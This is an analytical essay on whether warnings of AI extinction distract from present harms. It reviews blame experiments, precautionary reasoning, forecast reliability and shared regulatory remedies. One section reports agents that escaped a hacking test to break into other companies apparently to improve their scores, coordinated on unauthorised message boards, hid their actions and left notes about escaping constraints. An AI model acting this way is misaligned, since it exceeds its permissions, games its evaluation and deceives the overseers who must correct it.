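Institutions can blame software for their decisions whether or not anyone believes that computers might take over. Police arrested Williams more than three years before the pause letter, and Joo gives another early example in *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (2024). In December 2020, Stanford's hospital gave only 7 of its more than 1,300 resident physicians a place in the first round of Covid vaccinations, although some administrators and remote workers were on the list. The hospital's leaders blamed "very complex algorithms", and protesting doctors chanted "Algorithm sucks". The algorithm was a set of rules that people at the hospital had written. The critics therefore have to claim that warnings of extinction make this excuse more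 convincing.

### Experiments on blame

Several researchers have tested part of that claim by describing an AI in different ways and asking people whom they hold responsible.

In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (2020), Epstein, Levine and colleagues gave participants a story about a picture made with AI. Some versions said a human artist had used the AI as a tool, and others described the AI as itself an artist. The picture either sold at a prestigious auction or broke copyright law.

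Joo ran two such experiments. In one, 163 people read about an AI that gave high-status people priority for vaccines or censored important news. In half of the stories, the AI had a name, a height, a dog and a favourite film. In the other experiment, 101 people read about an AI that showed violent videos to a three-year-old, and some also read that it was called Tony, could make intentional decisions and liked to play the guitar.

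*Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (Petersen and Almor, 2025) is the closest test of DAIR's point because it changed only the grammar. Its 122 student participants read about "Dr. A.I.", a medical chatbot whose advice put several people in hospital and killed one. In one version, Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended a dangerous home cure". In the other, the company designed Dr. A.I. and a dangerous recommendation "was generated by" it.

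| Event in the story | Scale | Blame on the AI | Blame on people and companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture made with AI | Responsibility ratings | Higher when the AI was an agent | Lower for the artist, higher for the technologist who built the AI |
| Unfair vaccine list or censored news | 1 to 7 | 2.4 without a personality, 3.0 with one | Company: 5.6 without, 6.0 with (not significant) |
| Violent videos shown to a child | Shares of 100% | 5.8% without a personality, 10.2% with one | Company: 29.5% without, 23.2% with |
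| Dangerous medical advice | 1 to 100 | 49.1 as an instrument, 49.9 as an agent | Company: 69.3 as an instrument, 72.1 as an agent |

Giving an AI a personality or calling it an artist made people blame it more. Whether the company then got less blame seems to depend on how the researchers asked. In the experiment with the violent videos, participants had to divide 100 per cent of the blame among the AI, its managers, the programmer, the company and the government, so any extra share for the AI had to come from somebody else. When participants could rate each party separately, the company's rating did not fall. The evidence that the company's share fell is also weak. Joo used one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction, and reported a p-value of 0.045. A two-sided test would roughly double that, putting it above the usual threshold of 0.05.

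Changing only the grammar barely changed the averages. Petersen and Almor found that the agent wording lowered the company's responsibility (p = 0.036), but only in a regression that lets the effect of wording vary with people's experience of AI. That estimate need not match the simple averages, which went slightly the other way. The students who knew least about AI blamed Dr. A.I. more when the wording made it the agent. Both versions ended with the families preparing to sue the company, which reminded every reader who was responsible, and neither version stated that the company had made a mistake. The researchers didn't test a sentence that names the people at fault, as the longer description of Williams's arrest does.

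Epstein and colleagues found that describing the AI as an agent led participants to assign less responsibility to the artist who used it and more to the technologist who had created the learning algorithm. Participants shifted fines and rewards in the same direction. If this carried over to Detroit, talk of intelligent machines would shift some blame from the police to the vendor. DAIR would then be right that such talk lets someone escape responsibility, but wrong that it is the builders.

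Two other studies suggest that people can blame both a machine and its maker. In *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), participants who cited the AI's own role to explain their judgement blamed its developers more, and those who thought it made no sense to blame a machine blamed developers less. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), people still held developers responsible when the AI played the leading part in causing the harm.

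### When blame has to add up to 100 per cent

American juries in negligence cases often have to divide fault into percentages, but a machine cannot pay damages. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors to see what happens to the machine's share. Each read two of four stories, which included a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice and an AI that deleted a business's data. They divided the fault among the victim, the person using the AI, the company that deployed it and the AI itself. They then learned that an AI is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and divided the fault again.

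Of the 190 people whose first answers passed a comprehension check, 69 (36 per cent) gave the AI some of the fault in at least one story. One of them gave the AI 65 per cent of the fault for the deleted data and the company none, because the company "wasn't directly involved in the deletion", which is the reasoning DAIR feared.

Three participants first divided the blame in a story about a leaked manuscript the same way, with 10 per cent for the victim, 40 for the company, 35 for the user and 15 for the AI. In the second round, one of them moved the AI's 15 per cent to the company. Another split it among the other three in proportion to their shares, which gave the victim 12 per cent, the company 47 and the user 41. The third gave the victim 25, the company 30 and the user 45, which lowered the company's share by 10 points. If the loss were $100,000 and the court deducted the victim's share,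 the victim would get $90,000 under the first participant's division and $75,000 under the third's.

Of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, 71 (73 per cent) gave the victim or the user a noticeably larger share in the second round. That figure overstates the problem if jurors may reasonably increase everyone's share in proportion. Compared with a proportional increase, the victim or the user did worse in 26 of 95 answers (27 per cent). So blaming the machine does sometimes cost the victim money. But Nguyen and colleagues did not vary how they described the AI, and people who thought of their everyday AI systems as humanlike were at most slightly more likely to blame the AI in the stories. Many of the jurors who blamed a machine may have done so because it deleted the files, not because they thought it had a mind.

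The law can treat an AI as an agent and still hold the company responsible. An employer is usually responsible for what its employees do at work, even though they make their own decisions and sometimes disobey. Nguyen and colleagues describe a Pennsylvania case in which a jury assigned 19 per cent of the fault to an employee and 45 per cent to the employer, and the court held the employer responsible for the combined 64 per cent. A court that treated an AI as an employee would add its share to the company's in the same way. The European Union instead applies product liability rules, which do not require proof of negligence, to AI products released from 9 December 2026. Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions divides the fault in discrimination cases between developers and deployers.

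The shifting of blame from companies to machines matters more now that some systems act in ways nobody asked for. Nguyen and colleagues cite the AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic that broke into other organisations' computers in 2026. An accurate description would include what the agents did, but leaving out the companies would repeat the mistake of saying "the algorithm erred".

None of these experiments used a warning of catastrophe. Describing an AI as having a dog and a favourite film is very different from warning that humans could lose control of AI, as Hinton fears. Someone who shares his fear may be angrier with the companies for building such systems at all. Researchers could test the critics' claim with Hoes and Gilardi's design by showing half the participants headlines about extinction, telling everyone about Williams's arrest, and asking them to rate how much the software,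 DataWorks Plus and the Detroit police were each to blame.

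## Does the argument depend on the catastrophe being unlikely?

Even if the warnings do divert effort, the critics have a complaint only if that effort would have done more good where it was. The quickest way to defend this premise is to say that the catastrophe won't happen, which is roughly what Hanna and Bender meant by calling it imaginary. But Müller and Spielkamp take long-term risks seriously and still make the complaint, so there must be another way to defend the premise.

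### The cost of being wrong

Price and Connelly replied to *Nature*'s editorial in July 2023. Neither was neutral, since Price, a philosopher, was a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Connelly, a historian, was its director at the time. They say they take no side on how dangerous AI is, but they object to the editors' standard of evidence. They argue that some of the field's leading scientists had warned of disaster, and that the editors could not have had comparable expertise on the other side, let alone enough to be nearly certain. They compare this to reckless driving, which is an offence even if nobody gets hurt, because the driver ignored what might happen.

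Price and Connelly's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. The night before its launch in January 1986, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the rubber seals in its booster rockets, argued for hours that it was too cold to fly. Thiokol's managers agreed at first, then overruled them when NASA officials objected, and seven people died. NASA had people whose job was to judge such warnings, but Price and Connelly think nobody had that job for AI in 2023, so the duty fell on any institution with enough influence to shape the debate, including *Nature*.

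In his 2024 paper, Price summed up the principle as "big bang, low bar". The worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Emergency departments follow this principle when they test many healthy people who have mild chest pain, because an unnecessary test is a much smaller mistake than sending home someone who is having a heart attack.

The chance of harm needed to justify a precaution can be very low. In a hypothetical case, a householder can call out an engineer for £100, and the engineer always finds and fixes the fault. A dripping pipe might do £500 of damage, so the call is worth making only if the chance of that damage is above one in five (100 ÷ 500). A faint smell of gas might mean losing a house worth £500,000, so the call is worth making if the chance of that loss is above one in 5,000. The householder should therefore call about the gas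 even though the smell is probably harmless.

Price uses airline safety to suggest a very crude upper limit on the risk we should accept from AI that could wipe out our species. He takes about 100,000 commercial flights a day, assumes three serious accidents a year, and rounds the result to one accident in ten million flights. The limit is cruder than he suggests, because the airline figure is a risk per flight and AI has no obvious equivalent of a flight.

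We can use the principle to judge when a danger deserves some attention, but not how much it deserves or which other problem should get less. Emergency departments can test everyone with chest pain because the test uses few resources. They would have to reconsider if each test took a surgeon away from an operation.

The principle can also count against the warnings. A war fought with AI weapons, which *Nature*'s editors thought doomsday talk might encourage, would also be a catastrophe. Anyone who applies the principle consistently has to consider the chance that the warnings lead to disaster, but Price considers only the harm of wrongly ignoring them.

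### Probabilities that nobody can check

Judging whether the probability of catastrophe exceeds even a low threshold requires some estimate of it. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that nobody has a sound estimate. Insurers can count past accidents among similar drivers, and astronomers can calculate how often large asteroids hit the Earth from the number of small ones and some physics. But no past event resembles extinction by AI, and no theory gives its probability, so forecasters have only their own judgement.

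The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in late 2022 in which AI experts and people with a good record in forecasting spent months trying to persuade one another. These were their estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100:

| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Experienced forecasters | Close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

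A forecaster's record doesn't help us choose between these numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor compare two forecasters who are right about everything, except that one never gives any event less than a 1 per cent chance. They calculate that, under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to find out which was better.

This is the critics' best reason for distrusting calculations like those Müller and Spielkamp object to. If nobody can check the probability, someone worried about a different catastrophe can use the same arithmetic to argue that it should come first. Narayanan and Kapoor compare the reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which even a tiny chance of hell is enough reason to believe in God.

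Price had answered a similar objection two months earlier. He accepts that a claim of a big enough disaster could justify forbidding anything, however improbable the disaster, but says this problem doesn't arise for AI because the claimed probabilities are far from tiny. That relies on numbers that Narayanan and Kapoor regard as guesses. His other answer, that governments often have to act on rough expert judgements, is better. Nobody had run large trials of the shuttle either. NASA's managers said they aimed for a one in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the risk at about one in 100, and this thousandfold disagreement was not a reason to ignore the engineers. However, Thiokol's engineers could point to a particular seal and explain what the cold would do to it, and in 2023 the people who feared a loss of control over AI had nothing so specific to point to.

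The two papers also place the burden of proof on opposite sides. Price places it on those who dismiss the danger, while Narayanan and Kapoor place it on those who want restrictions, because a state shouldn't limit people's freedom based on a belief that reasonable people can reject. Both can be right, since a warning can lead to different responses. Banning the release of open models is more like a conviction, and Price himself mentions that courts let some guilty people go free to avoid convicting the innocent. Holding a hearing is more like testing someone with chest pain. The distraction argument is mostly about hearings, headlines and grants, so Price's rule fits it better, provided that a hearing takes little time from other work, which may not be true for a committee with twenty days of hearings a year.

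Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader pointed out below the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is also hard to be confident that a policy would raise it.

### Would agreement about the risk settle the dispute?

At the end of the December 2023 blog post about Google searches and grants, its author writes that he no longer thinks it important whether one risk distracts from another. In his view, people disagree about extinction because they disagree about whether the danger is real, not because it lies in the future. He argues that everyone would make preventing extinction a priority if someone proved that it had more than a 10 per cent chance of happening in the next few decades, and that a minuscule chance would deserve no more of a legislator's time than the Mayan doomsday. He concludes that the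 argument about distraction is itself a distraction from the argument about how big the risks are. He adds that writers on AI ethics rarely estimate the scale of present harms either and usually offer an anecdote or two, though he names Obermeyer's study of the health-care program as an exception.

He is right about much of the disagreement, as the study of Lex Fridman's podcast guests suggests. But his examples cover only a very high probability and a tiny one. Two officials who both put the risk at 1 per cent could still disagree if one multiplies it by eight billion lives and the other agrees with Müller and Spielkamp that no such calculation can justify violating a person's rights.

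They could also disagree about whether the talk does any good. In the gas example, the engineer always fixes the leak. If he only agreed that the smell was alarming and went home, the householder would have wasted £100, whether the chance of an explosion was one in 5,000 or one in two. Suppose a committee spends ten hours on superintelligence without reducing the danger, when it could have spent them restoring benefits that a computer had wrongly denied to 2,000 families. That would be a bad use of the time even if superintelligence is very dangerous. Anna, the hypothetical committee employee, could make this complaint and still fear losing control of AI.

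The distraction argument can work without the claim that catastrophe is unlikely, but its defenders then have to show that the warnings achieve nothing, or less than the same effort would achieve elsewhere. Whether they can show this varies from case to case. The British institute founded during the alarm of 2023 has paid for research on controlling highly capable systems, which could reduce the risk. It is less clear what Schumer achieved by asking his guests for their p(doom).

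In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (May 2023), Lazar, Howard and Narayanan take the risk seriously but dispute its priority. They accept that recent advances may have made a rogue system more likely. But they think a global priority should be urgent as well as important, and that people who misuse AI, even through negligence, are the more immediate danger. They also fear the rules company heads were requesting would strengthen the people best placed to use AI to gain power and wealth. They ask why anyone should trust us to handle future systems if we won't do the hard work on the present ones.

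The article's evidence that a rogue AI is a long way off comes partly from the signatories' behaviour. It argues that if the company heads believed current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should have shut down their data centres and handed everything to governments. This is a fair challenge, but it proves little about the danger, because a company head may believe the systems are that dangerous and still carry on, thinking that stopping alone would only let a competitor build the same thing.

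### What the 2026 incidents change

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed a break-in that it said an autonomous AI agent system had carried out from start to finish (Hendrix, 2026, *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance*). Hugging Face didn't know whose agents they were. OpenAI confirmed on 21 July that they were its own (Fortune, 2026). It had been testing its models' hacking abilities, and the agents had left the test environment and entered another company's systems without being told to, apparently to do better on the test. Agents from Anthropic had also broken into four other companies and agents from Meta into one (Futrelle, 2026, *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*). The agents in the Hugging Face case, about 1,200 of them, coordinated on message boards that they had set up without permission, and some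 tried to hide what they had done.

These events make it hard to keep calling loss of control a fantasy. People can still unplug the servers, as Meredith Whittaker pointed out in 2023, but someone has to notice a problem first, and OpenAI didn't notice for several days, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. The article, whose writer discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, also cites a Reuters report that an OpenAI agent had left notes, apparently for later versions of itself, about escaping the company's internal constraints. Reuters could not establish whether the notes were connected to the break-in.

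The incidents support only the early steps of the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe. The agents pursued a goal in a way their designers had not wanted, and they avoided supervision. The argument also requires a system to resist correction successfully and improve its own abilities until they far exceed ours. Futrelle, who thinks the danger is real, says the agents showed no superhuman intelligence.

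Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a sceptic thought the chance of catastrophe was one in a thousand, and thinks incidents like these are five times as likely in a world that is heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. She should now put the chance at about one in 200. She still thinks catastrophe is very unlikely, but the new figure is well above the bar Price would set. If she had thought catastrophe impossible, no incident could have changed her mind, since any multiple of zero is zero.

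People closer to the events have given much higher figures. Ajeya Cotra, one of the independent researchers who investigated the attack, wrote that it felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. Franzen (2026) reports in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI causing extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. These are personal judgements, and Narayanan and Kapoor's objections apply to them as much as to the estimates of 2022. Franzen still worries more about people using AI to oppress, hurt and kill one another, a view close to that of Lazar, Howard and Narayanan three years earlier.

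The critics have adapted the distraction argument to the incidents. Combs (2026), in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*, reports that Timnit Gebru complained that the press was talking about "rogue" models instead of what OpenAI had done. On the AI Now Institute's website, Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, calls the rogue story a distraction from the company's neglect of basic engineering practices. DAIR made the same complaint about blame in 2023, but this time the complaint concerns the event that alarmed the safety researchers.

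Khlaaf thinks the models have no autonomy or intent. But if she is right that ordinary care would have prevented the break-in, that isn't very reassuring, because a company's carelessness is one of the more likely ways to lose control of a more capable system. Platformer argues that a laboratory can be fully responsible for its models and still not fully control them. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute also blamed the company, telling Combs that if a chemical firm's product ate through its container, nobody would marvel at the chemistry.

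Other sceptics still doubt that AI will cause extinction but no longer claim there is nothing to worry about. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, but points out that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous. Arc Digital's *Fear of Hypothetical AI Scenarios Distract from the Real World Problems* concedes that existential risk "deserves some attention" but objects to fixating on it.

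In *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor accept that governments spend far too little on preventing catastrophes. A 2019 report, published before Covid, estimated that preparing properly for pandemics would cost most countries one or two dollars per person a year, and governments mostly didn't pay it. Narayanan and Kapoor also think it is worth studying whether swarms of agents could disable the whole internet. But they think the warnings of extinction, though sincere, are wrong and make AI less safe. They say the summer's break-ins received far less coverage than Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September.

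They give no figures for this, and Coxon's warning doesn't seem to have caused the earlier lack of coverage, because the Hugging Face story broke in July, seven weeks before he resigned. Narayanan and Kapoor offer a simpler explanation, that hacks are in the news every day and this one did no known harm to ordinary people.

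## The reply that both can be addressed, and the critics' answers

Most people who warn of an AI catastrophe say that governments should deal with present harms as well. This reply to the distraction argument can mean several things. Some people mean that worry about one kind of harm increases worry about the other, and some mean that the same rules would reduce both. Others think that present harms could grow into a catastrophe, or that people who disagree about extinction can still support the same law. The critics answer some of these claims much better than others.

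### Does one worry feed the other?

Some AI safety writers compare the dispute with complaints about the police. They say nobody claims that talk of incompetent officers distracts from corrupt ones. Newspapers have no fixed quota of police stories, so if readers care about police incompetence, editors will probably print more about corruption too, and less about topics such as diet drugs or house prices. By the same reasoning, someone alarmed by rogue AI should take more interest in biased AI.

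The comparison works only for people who think both problems are real. Meredith Whittaker called the extinction scenario a ghost story. To anyone who agrees with her, warnings of extinction are like news reports that ghosts are possessing police officers. A reformer whom every interviewer asked about ghosts would understandably call them a distraction from police corruption. He might be wrong about the effect, since the ghost reports could bring corruption more coverage than it ever had. But he would also fear that the public would stop listening to him once it tired of ghosts.

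Some safety advocates have a similar fear about the ethics camp. They say that many American officials now dislike the word "safety" because they associate it with campaigns against bias, but will listen to a warning about extinction once someone explains it to them. Britain's decision to drop bias from its AI institute's remit and keep loss of control is at least consistent with this. Politicians who dislike one cause may trust the other less, so each cause could weaken the other.

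Arvind Narayanan wrote in 2023 that the pause letter made existing harms harder to tackle. After Hoes and Gilardi published their experiments with headlines, he said that he had been wrong about the distraction argument and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He also didn't think the warnings had hurt the coalitions that influence policy. In his view, the safety and ethics camps had often benefited from each other since Biden's executive order, although they were generally unwilling to work together. A critic's decision to give up his own argument is some evidence against it, but the order was the only example he named.

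A forum post, *Focus on existential risk is a distraction from the real issues*, makes the opposite case. It argues that lawyers paid to draft a bill to prevent extinction may leave out provisions on current harms, and that focusing on one thing usually means saying no to others. It compares this to a brochure for an Arctic trip that recommends cameras for photographing the tundra but never mentions visas or warm clothes. The post drew many downvotes, and one reader asked whether it was satire, but its point about the lawyers is sound.

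That point is about a few people's time, while the comparison with the police is about a whole country's. The warnings could therefore push a clause on hiring software out of one bill and also draw enough interest for a second bill.

### Shared causes and shared remedies

People argued well before 2023 that the two concerns belong together. Baum (2016) wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that those who worry about short-term issues and those who worry about long-term ones will both struggle as long as researchers build AI for its own sake. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, thought it a mistake to see the two sets of issues as disconnected. In the abstract, they wrote that policies and collaborations developed now could significantly affect long-term outcomes, and that people working on immediate problems could use forecasts made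 by those concerned with the long term.

*AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (Brauner and Chan, 2023), published in *Time* ten weeks after the extinction statement, makes a more specific version of this reply. Brauner and Chan had volunteered to help write the statement and collect signatures, so they were defending their own work. They argue that present harms and extinction risk share root causes. One is that nobody knows how to design AI systems that reliably behave as intended, as with the health-care program that scored patients by cost. Another is competitive pressure combined with limited accountability. Microsoft rushed out its Bing chatbot, which then threatened and insulted users. The Dutch tax authority relied on AI risk profiles and wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud, driving them into poverty. Brauner and Chan fear that the same causes could one day leave AI in charge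 of economies and armies before anyone can make it do what people want.

The first cause is less similar across the cases than a summary suggests. The health-care program predicted cost, as its designers told it to, and they could have told it to predict illness instead. Safety researchers fear a system whose real goal nobody can inspect and which resists any attempt to change it. Choosing a better prediction target would not help with such a system. Competition doesn't explain the Dutch scandal, because a tax authority has no competitors. Limited accountability is the best candidate for a common cause, since it fits both the Dutch case and Heidy Khlaaf's account of the Hugging Face break-in, in which a company neglected ordinary engineering practice.

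Brauner and Chan propose four remedies:

- democratic oversight of computing power and data, so that governments can see who is using large amounts of computing and for what;
- independent audits of AI laboratories, with standards that a public agency enforces;
- meaningful human oversight of critical decisions, and no very risky uses such as lethal autonomous weapons;
- more money for making AI safe and transparent and for studying its social effects, including much more public money for groups outside the industry.

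Those who argue that society can address both present harms and extinction risk admit that the work involved sometimes differs. The arrest of Robert Williams shows how much the details of human oversight matter. People oversaw every step, and the detectives went ahead despite a printed warning. A duty of human oversight would have helped him only if it had also specified what the detectives had to check and the consequences for them if they didn't.

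### What different rules would catch

Suppose a country regulates anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the threshold in Biden's order. The developer must test the model for dangerous abilities, report the results to the government and protect the model from theft. A second country instead requires any employer that ranks job applicants with software to check whether it favours one group, tell rejected applicants about the software and let them appeal.

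A simple program that scores job applicants might learn from 100,000 old applications with 200 facts in each. If it goes through them 100 times and needs four operations per fact, training takes 100,000 × 200 × 100 × 4 operations, or 8 billion. The threshold is more than ten thousand trillion times higher. Lowering it would not help, because a threshold low enough to cover this program would also cover nearly everyone who uses a spreadsheet.

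The hiring rule applies equally to a simple program and the largest chatbot if an employer ranks applicants with them, but not to a model that nobody has yet put to use. Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, criticised the European Union's draft AI Act for a similar reason. They thought extra care was sensible where AI controls critical infrastructure, but didn't think the area of use could account for all the risk.

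| Case | Computing rule | Hiring rule |
|---|---|---|
| Small program that prefers men for computing jobs | Misses it | Catches it |
| Very large chatbot that an employer uses to rank applicants | Covers the model, but tests for dangerous abilities may not reveal bias | Catches it |
| The Dutch fraud profiles | Misses them | Misses them |
| The arrest of Robert Williams | Misses it | Misses it |
| Very large model that can help someone make a biological weapon | Catches it, if the tests are good | Misses it |
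| OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face during a test | Catches them only if the duties apply before release | Misses them |
| Small system for designing medicines that proposes chemical weapons | Misses it | Misses it |

The critics are right that a rule about computing power does nothing for Williams or the Dutch families. But a rule about hiring does nothing for them either, and the computing rule also misses one of the clearest examples of catastrophic misuse. Addressing present harms alone would take a series of rules about how AI is used, and addressing catastrophe alone would take more than a computing threshold.

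An audit duty could do more for both camps. Independent inspectors would be able to examine any organisation that trains a very large model or uses software to make serious decisions about people, such as whom to hire, accuse of fraud or arrest. The organisation would have to hand over its records and could not punish employees who talk to the inspectors. The inspectors would publish what they find, and a regulator could order the organisation to stop. This would cover every case in the table except the small system for designing medicines. Both camps need the same legal powers, so they could campaign for them together.

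The inspectors' work would then vary greatly from place to place. At a company that uses software to rank job applicants, they could get an answer by counting ordinary outcomes. They might find that the software shortlisted 120 of 1,000 men and 60 of 1,000 equally qualified women. The women's rate is half the men's, and American regulators treat anything below four fifths as a warning sign.

Testers at an AI laboratory might try 1,000 times to make a model explain how to build a weapon and fail every time. By a rough statistical rule, the true success rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000. At that rate, someone who tried 10,000 times would succeed about 30 times. An error rate of 0.3 per cent would satisfy most people who check hiring software, but it is far too high for instructions on building weapons.

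The agency would need statisticians, employment lawyers and people who can question detectives to work on present harms, and hackers and weapons specialists to work on catastrophic risks. Its director would have to decide how many of each to hire, so the two concerns would still compete, but inside the agency, where fewer outsiders would notice. Ministers could also drop one of them, as they did with bias at Britain's AI institute. Campaigners could guard against this by asking for the law to set separate budgets.

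### How much the two fields have in common

Whether the same work serves both concerns also depends on what researchers in each field study. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the risks in 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with those in 1,780 safety papers. They found seven concerns shared by both fields, including opaque systems, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance, undisclosed training data and malicious use.

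Ethics and safety researchers often study the same topic but ask different questions about it. When ethics researchers study opaque systems, they ask, for example, whether a woman refused a loan by a bank's software can find out why, and what she could do about it. Safety researchers more often try to understand a model's inner workings so that they can monitor and control it. A tool that detects when a model is about to deceive its supervisors would not help her. Both fields also study models that anyone can download, but ethics researchers mostly ask who is accountable for them, while safety researchers ask who might misuse them.

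Other subjects belong almost entirely to one field. Ethics researchers study algorithmic management at work, environmental inequity and the lack of ways to appeal automated decisions. Safety researchers study systems that improve themselves, agents that collude, and models whose written reasoning doesn't match how they reached an answer. No shared remedy is likely to cover all of these.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found that the two sets of papers have become more alike over the years, mainly because safety papers have moved towards ethics papers. This would support the view that the fields are growing together, but the measure compares the language of titles and abstracts, and the researchers warn that AI writing tools may be making all scientific prose more similar. One of them categorised every paper by hand from its title and abstract, so someone else might have classified the papers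 differently.

The evidence from co-authorship is less encouraging. Roytburg and Miller found that a chain of at most five co-authorships connected 16.9 per cent of pairs made up of one author from each field, against 21.5 per cent when they assigned the field labels at random. They believe the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual, and propose conference sessions that require technical and social scientists to write together.

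They also propose shared benchmarks. A single test might check whether a model resists attempts to make it break its rules and whether it treats different groups fairly. This would suit people who worry about chatbots, but many ethics researchers study institutions, and a benchmark tests only the model. It would not have revealed what Detroit's police did with the match. Roytburg and Miller themselves report engineers' complaint that calls for justice or inclusion are hard to turn into specific changes to a model. In a joint project, the engineers would probably keep the goals they could measure and drop the rest.

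Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh see a related danger when the two groups share conferences and committees without arguing about their differences. People can then mention the other side's concerns to deflect criticism while changing nothing about their own work.

### Present harms that add up to a catastrophe

All of these proposals assume that catastrophe and present harms are separate problems. Kasirzadeh (2024) disagrees in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. She calls the familiar scenario of one abrupt event, such as a superintelligence taking over, "decisive". In her alternative, "accumulative" scenario, disinformation, surveillance, cyberattacks and lost jobs gradually weaken the institutions, markets and trust that hold a society together, until a shock it would once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

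Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country can recover from any crisis that destroys less than half of its economy, and that a bigger crisis comes on average once in a thousand years. Its chance of an unrecoverable collapse within thirty years is about 3 per cent. Years of smaller disruptions then weaken the country, so that it can recover only if a crisis destroys less than a fifth of its economy. Crises bigger than that come on average once in fifty years, so its chance of collapse within thirty years is now about 45 per cent, although crises are no more frequent than before.

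People who fear catastrophe would then have a reason to work on present harms, as they would with Müller and Spielkamp's route to collapse through weakened democracies. Kasirzadeh thinks this could reconcile the two camps. Toby Ord would not count such a collapse as an existential catastrophe unless it came down to a single decisive event. But that is a dispute about a word, and a slow collapse would be no less bad.

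The first of two more serious difficulties is that the size of the effect is unknown. Kasirzadeh leaves it to others to work out how much a given harm weakens a society and where the critical threshold lies. Without those estimates, anyone can say that the harm they already cared about leads to collapse. The downvoted forum post does this with Robodebt, an Australian scheme that wrongly demanded money from people on benefits, presenting it as an example of how extinction could come about. The scheme was a disgrace whether or not it could lead to extinction, but the post gives no steps from one to the other.

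The second difficulty matters more to the critics. A harm can be grave without weakening society as a whole. Neither Williams's arrest nor the unfair scores of Black patients in the health-care program brought civilisation closer to collapse. Ranking present harms by how much they contribute to a collapse would give nearly the opposite of the order AI ethics researchers want. Officials would put election deepfakes near the top and harms to small, powerless groups near the bottom, since everyone else can carry on without noticing those harms.

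Some critics use the connection between present and future harms to argue that work on catastrophe is mostly unnecessary. As Swoboda and colleagues summarize it, these critics hold that AI can threaten humanity only through human failings, such as careless design, reckless use and biased regulation. Since we already have good reasons to reduce those failings, the critics say, we need to spend little on scenarios of AI takeover. Swoboda and colleagues reply that we may have to study takeover to learn which failings are dangerous. They add that if every possible disaster counts as a human failing, the advice to reduce such failings gives no guidance.

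Safety advocates sometimes make the same argument in reverse. They say that halting development of the most powerful systems would also prevent many other harms, or at least give people time to deal with them, whereas work on bias would do nothing to prevent a takeover. But a halt would not affect the software that led to Williams's arrest. Each camp accepts attention to both problems as long as its own work comes first.

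### Agreeing on the law but not the reasons

People can support the same rule without sharing a theory. A Catholic and a socialist can both vote for a minimum wage. Constitutional lawyers call this an incompletely theorised agreement. Sætra and Danaher cite a proposal by Stix and Maas to apply the idea to AI, with algorithm audits and bans on military uses as the areas where the camps might cooperate.

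Sætra and Danaher recommend the methods that companies use to manage risk, which place each danger on a grid according to how likely it is and how much damage it would do. Bias would be extremely likely but limited in its effect compared with extinction, while a runaway AI would be unlikely but enormously damaging. They imagine a chemical company in which one executive worries about spills and another about whether the business can survive in the long run. A competent board would prepare for both dangers, with effort proportionate to each, rather than make the executives compete.

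The proportionate effort to spend on a risk may be very small. Companies can treat a risk, pass it on to someone else, stop the activity that causes it, or tolerate it. Sætra and Danaher say that a company could acknowledge the extinction statement and tolerate the risk for now. A critic could agree on those terms that both present harms and extinction risk can be addressed, and would concede little, but many of the statement's signatories could not accept those terms.

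Some critics refuse to discuss the grid at all. Emily Bender said that people who warn of extinction are "not natural allies" of those who work on present risks, and called them "johnny-come-latelys" who ignore years of earlier criticism. Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace longtermism to an ideology rooted in eugenics. Sætra and Danaher doubt that anyone who thinks this way would fill in a risk grid, and they think even a truce of convenience may be unlikely.

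Critics like Bender have a point about the grid. Filling in a square for extinction means accepting that extinction belongs there. Officials then need experts to say how likely it is, which gives safety researchers a permanent role. Even if the critics write zero in the square, they will have helped to put extinction on the grid. The comparison with a chemical company also overlooks that both executives already have a job and a place at the meeting, and that one board is responsible for both problems. AI has no such board, and the people harmed by today's systems seldom get a place at the meeting.

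This objection doesn't apply to a shared campaign for audits, because nobody in it has to say anything about extinction. The critics can still object that the partners would be unequal, as in Britain, where the taskforce on frontier AI got far more money than the challenge on discrimination. When one partner has far more money and better access to ministers, an agreement to pursue both aims can easily become that partner's plan, with only a short section on fairness.

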